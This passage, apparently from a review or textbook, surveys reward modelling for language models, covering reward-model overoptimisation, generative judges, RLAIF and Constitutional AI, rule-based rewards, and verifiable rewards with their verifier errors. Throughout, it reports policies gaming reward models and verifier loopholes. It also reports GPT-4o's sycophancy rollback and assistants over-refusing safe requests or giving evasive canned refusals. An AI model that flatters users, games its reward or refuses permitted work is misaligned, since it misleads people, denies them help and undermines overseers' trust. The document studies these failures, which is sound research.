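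Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same ones did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model faster than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started from a higher score, gained less and peaked at almost the same KL.

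They also used their formula to estimate the value of collecting new comparisons during training. If developers train a new reward model k times, at equal intervals during training, the true score at distance d should rise by βd log k. In the example above, two rounds instead of one would add 1.24 at d = 4.48. The calculation, which they did not test, assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It still gives a reason to return to labelers occasionally, even though the reward model can score any number of answers without them.

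### What later work changed

Some newer methods do without a separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in true quality with these methods, even though the policy has no separate scorer to exploit. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning curve above fitted this measure with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve, so the exact formula is uncertain. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that length is only one of the features a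 policy can exploit.

The effect of the amount of data remained untidy in the 2022 results. Aouad and colleagues derived an upper limit on the average gain in true quality:

gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget, s is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1% and M is 64,832, the size of OpenAI's dataset, the second term is about 7.2, so a KL budget above 7.2 cannot raise the limit beyond 3.8 standard deviations. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise that limit by only about 5%.

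This means the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in true scores. The experiments used best-of-n and a related method of reweighting the starting model's answers, so they are weaker evidence about PPO or GRPO. Since the formula is a limit, it cannot predict how far quality falls after a policy exceeds its budget.

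### Reward models that write an assessment first

The reward models described so far, which researchers call *scalar* reward models, read an answer once and immediately produce a number. Unlike generative reward models, they can't write out intermediate work, such as checking a calculation or comparing a claim with the prompt, before giving a score.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a small model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, to judge pairs of answers by imitating a much larger language model. They gathered about 109,000 pairs with a known preference and had the larger model write a structured assessment of every pair. Each assessment lists criteria that matter for the prompt, states which answer is better on each, and then names an overall winner. They discarded assessments that named the wrong winner and trained the small model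 on 20,000 of the rest.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the reward model itself as the policy. It wrote eight assessments of each pair, and in the standard recipe each assessment earned a reward of 1 if its final verdict matched the known preference and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforced the successful assessments. The researchers used only pairs that the model had judged correctly between two and six times out of eight, because when all eight rewards are equal, no assessment is above average and there is nothing to reinforce.

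Writing before giving a verdict can help because each token depends on the text before it. A model that has just noted a factual error in one answer can take it into account in its verdict. Developers can also change the standard by editing the instructions, whereas changing a scalar reward model's standard requires new comparisons. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a first step in which the model lists the differences between the two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. Differences in length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt specifies a particular style. The model then writes criteria based only on the material differences.

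The assessment may still not be the reason for the verdict. A model can pick the longer answer and then write criteria that favour it, and the standard reward will reinforce this whenever the longer answer is the preferred one. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in their own training. Rewarding only the final verdict raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of judgments on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. They then trained a separate model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the overall verdict, and rewarded the original model for agreeing with it. Combined with guidance from reference rubrics, this raised accuracy to 76.7% for verdicts and 65.8% for individual criteria. The figures for individual criteria are uncertain because a language model converted people's written feedback into the reference judgments.

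The assessments greatly increase the computing power needed for scoring. In *RLLM*, a project at Meta's FAIR laboratory, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues used 128 high-end GPUs to train each 32-billion-parameter generative reward model and another 64 to train a policy. For open-ended prompts, they had a model score two answers side by side, which is usually more reliable than scoring one alone. Such models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so they ran every comparison in both orders.

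With eight answers to a prompt, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 assessments. Comparing one randomly chosen answer with each of the other seven, again in both orders, takes 14, and scoring each answer alone takes eight. The longest runs had 1,000 steps with 32 prompts each, which means 256,000 assessments if the model scores each answer alone and about 1.8 million if it compares every pair. The extra comparisons improved results on difficult prompts. On the other open-ended tests, results mostly stopped improving once the model was comparing answers in pairs.

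### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark of answer pairs, but the ranking of models depends on the benchmark. In the results that Chen and colleagues collected, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, a scalar reward model with 27 billion parameters, scores 93.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.2% for their own 8-billion-parameter generative model. On RM-Bench, which penalises a preference for style over content, the generative model leads by 75.7% to 67.3%.

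The gap between the two types is wider on long documents. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on research reports, most of them between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, and matched the reports in each group to within 10% in length. Most of the generative models chose the better of two reports between 75% and 92% of the time, while the best scalar model did so 68% of the time. Size explains part of that gap, since the successful generative models were large general-purpose systems and a generative model with 7 billion parameters performed at chance. But a scalar model with 70 billion parameters reached only 66%, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Language models also produced the original rankings, using detailed rubrics, and people then removed the cases they clearly disagreed with, which could favour judges that reason like those language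 models.

Accuracy on any of these tests matters for training only if it leads to a better policy. In 2025, Malik and colleagues found that accuracy separated poor reward models from decent ones but was little help in ranking the decent ones. Whitehouse and colleagues later reached a similar result with newer models. They trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 real user prompts, using either a scalar reward model or an untrained copy of the policy's starting model as the judge. One of the scalar models, Skywork-Reward-V2, was the best publicly available model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o (for AlpacaEval) or GPT-4.1 (for Arena-Hard) preferred each policy's answers to a baseline's.

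| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Athene-RM-8B (scalar) | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, comparing pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

The leaderboard's best model was a good choice for AlpacaEval but barely improved the policy on creative writing, where Athene more than doubled the policy's win rate. Only the small generative judge did well on all three tests, although its lead on AlpacaEval is slight and its difference from Athene on creative writing is within the margin of error. Language models did all the grading here, so it is unknown whether people would see the same differences.

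Their experiments on competition mathematics, where known answers replace the grader, help to explain the mismatch. The policy solved 35.2% of the problems before training and 36.0% after training with Skywork's rewards. With an untrained generative judge of 32 billion parameters it reached 41.9%. Training that judge raised its accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones from 70% to 81%, and the policy's result to 43.4%. (A larger language model supplied the labels for this training in place of people.)

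The gain depended on training the judge on answers written by the policy itself. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges on answers from a weaker model and from a stronger one. These judges became more accurate on their own test sets but did not produce a better policy.

This fits the earlier observation that the answers in benchmarks come from many sources rather than from the policy being trained. To choose among good reward models, a developer may have to train a policy with each.

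### The GPT-4o rollback

A product usually combines several reward signals, and the combination can fail even when each signal is useful alone. This happened at OpenAI with GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT and its 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

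OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a passage that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, the company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it concedes that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

A weighted average shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and take some invented scores. A frank answer gets 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 70% and 30%, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.69, but with equal weights the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.60. Training then pushes the policy towards flattery, even though neither scorer has become less accurate. Any added signal takes influence from the existing ones unless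 developers rebalance the weights and check the outcome.

A thumbs-up also measures something different from the choices in the summarisation experiment. OpenAI's labelers could check each summary against the original post and a written standard, and they had no personal stake in the content. A ChatGPT user reacts to one answer, often about the user's own ideas, before finding out whether the advice was good. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback".

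Tests before the release gave mixed results. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. Some human testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. In A/B tests, where some users received the new version and others the old one, users responded well, which persuaded OpenAI to release it. But user approval was also part of the reward, and a model trained to win approval could be expected to pass such a test. The testers' unease was therefore more independent evidence.

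Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the summarisation paper and had since left OpenAI, welcomed the company's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. In comments collected in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

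## AI preference labels in place of human ones: Constitutional AI and RLAIF

A reward model can also learn from choices made by a language model. Developers show the language model a prompt and two answers, ask which is better, and use its choice in place of a human labeler's. The rest of the pipeline, including the pairwise loss, is the same as in OpenAI's summarisation experiment. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in contrast to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

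Anthropic developed the method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) partly to fix a problem with its human labels. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so an earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted an assistant that turns down harmful requests but explains why. They wrote 16 short principles, called a constitution, and had language models apply them.

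### From written principles to a reward

The process starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human comparisons to be helpful, with no training to avoid harm. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant names an app for doing so. The system then asks the assistant to critique its answer for harmful content, and the assistant writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The system then asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against hacking.

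The researchers ran this cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of the principles at random each time. They then trained a new model to imitate the revised answers. Training it on the original assistant's answers to ordinary requests as well kept it helpful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers.

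This new model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate *feedback model*, usually trained only to predict text, received the conversation, one of the principles, and the two answers marked A and B. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers took the feedback model's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next token and scaled them to sum to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the reward model learns to predict a 75% preference for A.

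These *soft* labels worked much better than recording only the winner. In the pairwise model, a preference of q corresponds to a score gap of log[q/(1 − q)], so a label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points, a label of 0.99 to 4.6, and a label of 1 to an infinite gap. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped its labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the gap to 0.41. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

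Constitutional AI used AI preference labels only for harmlessness. Its reward model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people, and then supplied the reward for both. People also wrote the principles, some worked examples for the models to follow, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. A language model wrote the other harmful prompts.

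### What Anthropic measured

Crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and chose the better of the two answers to each message. Bai and colleagues used about 18,400 of these choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, for 24 versions of their models. Policies trained with AI harmlessness labels were rated significantly more harmless than policies trained with human ones, and were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. The policies trained with AI labels were also almost never evasive.

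The comparison gave the AI labels an advantage, however. The researchers told the crowdworkers who judged the final models to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive answer if both were equally harmless. The human labels dated from before that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably taught the baseline's reward model to favour evasion. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model judges harm better than people do. It is stronger evidence that AI labels are easier to update, because the researchers could rewrite a few sentences when they changed their minds about what they wanted, instead of collecting new labels.

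Over-optimisation appeared here too. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, used all 16 principles when labelling, and softened the labels. They thought the answers improved, but they judged this by reading samples.

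### Google's direct comparison

A fair comparison of the two kinds of label requires training otherwise similar policies on each. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The human labels came from OpenAI's summarisation project and Anthropic. A large version of Google's PaLM 2 model relabelled the same pairs of responses. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders because position influenced its choice. The policies and reward models were the smallest version of PaLM 2.

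Three people independently judged each set of answers. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the answers from different policies. The table shows how often they preferred one policy to another. The figures in brackets are estimates for answers of equal length. The baseline is the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
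| Human labels against baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in this table is statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, the raters marked each answer as harmful or harmless. They judged 64% of the baseline's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human labels and 88% for the model trained with AI labels. The difference between human and AI labels is statistically significant here.

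These results are surprising because the AI labels often disagreed with the human ones. With the best instructions for each task, the large PaLM 2 model matched the human choice in 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpful-dialogue pairs and 72% of harmless-dialogue pairs. The summary figure covers only pairs where the human labeler was confident. Reward models trained on AI labels also predicted human choices less accurately on every task. On helpful dialogue, for example, their accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 76.0% for those trained on human labels.

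Part of the explanation is that this test favours human labels. Its correct answers came from the same groups of people as the human training labels, so a reward model that had learned their quirks would score higher. Lee and colleagues also found that the less accurate of two reward models trained on AI labels led to the better policy. Giving the AI labeller detailed instructions and having it write out its reasoning produced a less accurate reward model than simple instructions did (74.2% against 77.9%), but raters preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time.

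Even a poor labeler was useful. The smallest PaLM 2 matched human choices on summaries only 62.7% of the time, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position in both answer orders. A policy trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, or 59% after adjusting for length, the same as with the large labeler. Averaging both orders cancels much of the position bias, and training a reward model on tens of thousands of labels can average out some of the remaining noise.

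### Using the labeler's score directly

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model, which becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers it learned from. In their variant, called direct RLAIF, PaLM 2 instead grades every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average grade, weighted by the probability of each:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

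If the model gives grade 7 a probability of 0.5, grade 8 a probability of 0.3 and grade 9 a probability of 0.2, the score is 7.7. Two answers whose most likely grade is 7 can therefore earn different rewards. The researchers rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

With the smallest PaLM 2 as the grader, the policy beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. When raters compared summaries directly, they preferred this policy 60% of the time (56% after adjusting for length) to the one whose reward model was trained on the same small model's labels. However, the grader has to run on every answer throughout training, which takes a lot of compute when the grader is large. On helpful dialogue, the grader was an exact copy of the starting policy, so the model improved by learning from its own judgments.

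### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the meaning of "harmful" up to the model. OpenAI wanted to enforce a detailed policy on which requests to refuse and in what tone. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) splits that policy into *propositions*, simple true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model is more accurate when it judges narrow statements like these than when it rates an answer against the whole policy.

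The grader answers yes or no to each proposition, and the probability of "yes" becomes a number φ between 0 and 1. Further numbers estimate whether the whole answer belongs to a class such as "ideal" or "disallowed". The total reward is

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, and each weight w determines how much a proposition or class counts. Depending on whether the policy calls for a firm refusal, a gentle one or a full answer, there are between 18 and 23 of these numbers.

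To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt whose correct order they knew. For a request that calls for refusal, these were one good refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. For every pair in which answer a should beat answer b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)),

which falls to zero once a leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives dangerous instructions 2.0, a polite refusal 0.5 and a judgmental refusal 0.4, so that the dangerous answer wins. Weights of +1.5 for refusing, −1 for judgmental language and −3 for forbidden content change the totals to −1.0, 2.0 and 0.9. The order is now right and every gap is larger than one, so the loss is zero. With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

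The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to refine the grader's instructions. On those answers, the largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, compared with 74.8% for the next largest.

The paper compares the method with training on helpfulness alone and with training on helpfulness plus safety comparisons by experienced human annotators. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which policy had produced them.

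| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse might still choose the policy trained with human labels. That policy was also the safest on 790 risky prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, rated 98.8% of the policy's answers safe, compared with 95.2% for rule-based rewards and 85.7% for helpfulness alone.

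The policy trained on human labels did poorly on safe requests partly because of how OpenAI had collected the labels. The first version refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe requests in the data included a refusal as an example of a bad answer, so the reward model had little evidence that refusing could be wrong. The researchers added refusals by hand and trained again, and the table shows results for this corrected version. A better-balanced set of human labels might have reduced over-refusal further. Rule-based rewards avoid this form of the problem because the rule penalises any needless refusal the policy writes.

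Mu and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, where people cannot easily state what they want as simple rules. They suggest using rules for the requirements that are easy to state, such as avoiding slang, and human comparisons for qualities like coherence. Another option is to write separate criteria for each prompt.

### Whose preferences do AI labels pass on?

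In all these methods, the labels may only repeat the preferences of the labelling model, and so of the people who wrote its training text and shaped its behaviour. Lee and colleagues warn that training could amplify the labelling model's biases, and recommend carefully trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

But human labels have the same problem. In OpenAI's safety project, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Such preferences are hard to find among tens of thousands of labels, whereas anyone can read 16 principles. Bai and colleagues argue that developers always choose some set of principles, even if they never write them down. They admit that they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way, and think a wider group should revise them.

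But labels can pass on preferences that readable principles don't reveal. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write lists of numbers and used a copy of it, told that it loved cats, as the judge. For each prompt, they chose the list whose probability rose most when the judge had this instruction. Training on those choices made the first model more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, and reversing the choices made it less likely. The effect was weaker for pandas.

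The same thing can happen in GRPO. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented words or numbers, and rewarded each list according to the probability assigned to it by a judge model with a preference for one animal. The judge slightly favoured invented words that shared letters with the animal's name. In 17 of 48 settings, the trained model's preference shifted measurably towards that animal. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by only about 7%, and the model's actual choices barely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and the trained model came from different model families.

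In both experiments, the scores came from the judge's probabilities for meaningless text. A judge that compares real answers for quality gives much stronger signals about other things, which could mask a hidden preference or convey a more obvious one. The results still suggest choosing a labeler from a different family than the policy, although failing to detect an effect doesn't rule it out.

### Bias, noise and cost

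*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that an AI labeler prefers an answer and the probability that a person does. By this definition, human labels are unbiased even when the people are misguided. Bias in this sense measures how closely the AI labeler matches people, which is a narrower question than whether its labels are good.

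The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are consistent but high in bias. Extra labels reduce noise far more than they reduce bias. If each of three people independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time but always repeats its choice is still right 80% of the time after three attempts. Lee and colleagues found that averaging 16 sampled assessments of each summary pair lowered agreement with people from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, perhaps because random sampling produced worse reasoning.

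AI labels also depend on how developers ask for them. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) used the same three tasks as Lee and colleagues and found that a model agreed with human labels more often when it scored each answer separately than when it compared answers side by side. Whitehouse and colleagues, however, consider side-by-side comparison usually more reliable, so developers may need to test both formats on their own task.

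People may also call a tie where an LLM judge prefers one response. In a small test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority verdict of four LLM judges favoured a trained policy over its starting model in 63.3% of comparisons and the starting model in 13.3%. Non-expert human annotators called many more ties, favouring the trained policy in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%. When ties are excluded, the trained policy won 83% of the time with the LLM judges and 85% with the people. In training, GRPO would amplify the extra distinctions that the LLM judges made.

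The strongest argument for AI labels is their low price. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The textbook gives 2026 prices of under $0.01 for an AI label and $1 or more for a human one. At those prices, labeling the 182,831 comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost under $1,900 with a model and about $183,000 or more with people.

Developers can also use both human and AI labels. People and AI together curated the preference data for the leaderboard-topping reward model mentioned earlier, from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Simply mixing the two kinds of label may not help, though. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting policy was no better than with human labels alone.

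Which examples people label seems to matter more than how many they label. *RLTHF* (2025) started with AI labels and sent selected examples to people. With 6–7% of the human annotations, its policies did better than policies trained on the full set of human labels, which the paper attributes to cleaner training data. When people labeled the same number of randomly chosen examples instead, the resulting policies were significantly worse.

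## Checking answers against a reference: from exact match to free-form answers

Developers don't need preference labels from humans or AI when a program can check an answer, as it can in much of mathematics and coding. A program can also check whether a response follows some instructions, such as a limit of 100 words. Researchers call the resulting scores *verifiable rewards*, and several groups have tried to extend them to answers that no simple program can check.

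### Replacing the reward model with a check

At the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They kept PPO and the KL penalty but replaced the reward model with a function:

v(x, y) = 10 if answer y to prompt x is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The training set contained 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems from two public collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). For these, a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. The other half were ordinary instructions with an added constraint, such as a word limit, and each type of constraint had its own checking function. People had already written the mathematics answers, so most of the new work was writing the checking functions.

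The table shows percentage scores before and after this training for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had already been trained on preference comparisons. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable constraints.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
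| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains are modest and mostly limited to the rewarded skills. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, but those models tended to do worse on other tests. Even a check that marks every answer correctly can leave out most of what the designers want from the model. Policies that moved further from the starting model usually had lower average scores. Lambert and colleagues describe this as over-optimisation, and they also saw it on the prompts with constraints.

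They also tried adding a reward model's score to the check. This made the results noisier, and the check alone did better on GSM8K. The reward model was still useful for initializing PPO's value network.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek used verifiable rewards on a much larger scale. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags, and it did not depend on how the model reasoned.

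Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the program scored about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one.

Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and retraining the reward model to fix this takes a lot of computing power.

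The tests used to check a program can also contain mistakes. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built tests for 7,655 competition programming problems whose original tests were not public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. The researchers ran the candidate tests on solutions known to be correct and threw out invalid tests, which would have rejected good code. From the rest, they selected tests that exposed flaws in solutions known to be incorrect, because a weak set of tests would have accepted bad code.

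The reward for R1-Zero also did not measure readability. The model's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance on the tests, but they kept it because people find the result easier to read.

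In R1's development, verifiable rewards also did little for open-ended answers. Between two intermediate versions, training focused on reasoning raised AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0%. On the tests that language models judge, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

For general prompts, DeepSeek therefore went back to reward models. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons labelled by its DeepSeek-V3 model, and another for safety on 106,000 labelled answers. The researchers used these reward models only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last round of reinforcement learning, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. In that round, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. Part of this gain may reflect a standard shared by the training and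 the benchmarks, because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the comparisons using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

### Model verifiers for differently worded answers

Outside mathematics, even short answers can take many forms. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a physics question with the reference answer "4.9 J". A rule-based program marked a model's answer of "4.9 N·m" wrong, although a joule is a newton-metre. The program also rejected a correct pair of pressures because the answer was a full sentence and gave one value as 26.32 instead of 26.3.

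Ma and colleagues replaced the program with a *model verifier*, a language model that receives the question, the reference and the policy's short final answer. It generates its reasoning, then a verdict on whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. They considered a large model such as Gemini 2.0 too expensive to run on every answer in training, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate Gemini's verdicts.

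The questions came from educational websites and forums. Ma and colleagues kept only those with an answer written by a person, and had Gemini pick out the ones with a short, checkable answer. Gemini then attempted each question eight times. The researchers dropped the questions it always got right, which were too easy, and those it always got wrong, many of which were probably faulty. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects from physics to finance.

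The reward for an answer that passed the verifier was

R = 1 − 0.05 × min(10, |length of reference − length of answer|),

so a correct answer that was six units longer than the reference earned 0.7, and no correct answer earned less than 0.5. If the program could not find a final answer, the reward was −0.5.

After this training, the score of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Some of the gain came from the wider range of questions, since an otherwise similar model trained only on the mathematics questions reached 56.9%. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, the model trained only on mathematics scored 29.8%, while the one trained on the full range scored 34.2%.

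### Correct answers rejected, wrong answers accepted

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish the two errors. To measure how often verifiers reject correct answers, Ma and colleagues took 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct. The rule-based program rejected 77.8% of them, and the model verifier rejected 21.3%. The comparison favours the model verifier, which was trained on Gemini's verdicts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

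The program's error rate depends heavily on the type of answer and was highest for lists and answers in words. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a checker built on the same software, Math-Verify, agreed with a blind human check on 195 of 200 answers to mathematics problems with whole-number solutions. The other five were correct answers that it rejected because they were not in the required box.

Ma and colleagues' sample cannot be used to measure how often a verifier accepts wrong answers, because Gemini had judged every answer in it correct. *VerifyBench* (2025) tested verifiers on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology and found that general-purpose language models handle varied wording well but have low precision, meaning too many of the answers they accept are wrong. Specialised verifiers did better overall. Given only the final answer, the best of them was right about 96% of the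 time in chemistry, 94% in physics and 90% in biology. A more lenient verifier will usually reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones, so developers have to decide which error does more damage.

Rejecting correct answers mostly wastes training data. Suppose that four of the eight answers in a GRPO group are correct and that the verifier rejects each correct answer independently 77.8% of the time. In 37% of such groups, it will reject all four, so all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. In the other groups, the update makes the rejected correct answers less likely, along with the wrong ones.

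The rule-based program rejects correct answers written in particular formats, so its errors follow a pattern. If it accepts "4.9 J" and rejects "4.9 N·m", training makes the first form more common. This partly corrects the error, but it also teaches the policy to write in one format. This may be why such a high rejection rate did only limited harm in Ma and colleagues' direct comparison, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with each verifier. Training with the model verifier gave 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 58.1% for the rule-based program, but the gap on mathematics was only 50.4% to 50.0%. With the rule-based program, progress on MMLU-Pro stopped at about step 60.

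*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly found that a strong model verifier mattered a great deal in training when the answers were hard to check, but the choice of verifier made little difference on a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers.

Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous, because the error can grow. If a verifier accepts a type of wrong answer, the policy writes more answers of that type and earns more reward for them. The effect is strongest on hard questions, where few answers are accepted. If the verifier accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each answer when it accepts four. On a question the policy cannot solve, a wrongly accepted answer therefore strongly reinforces the error, and the group contains no correct answers to counteract it. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, from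 Columbia University, a policy first learns the errors that it already makes often and that the verifier often accepts.

Rule-based checks can also reward answers that don't deserve it. A random guess at a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and checking only the final answer cannot distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning. But lucky guesses are less of a problem than a fixed flaw in a verifier, because no particular guess is reliably correct across questions.

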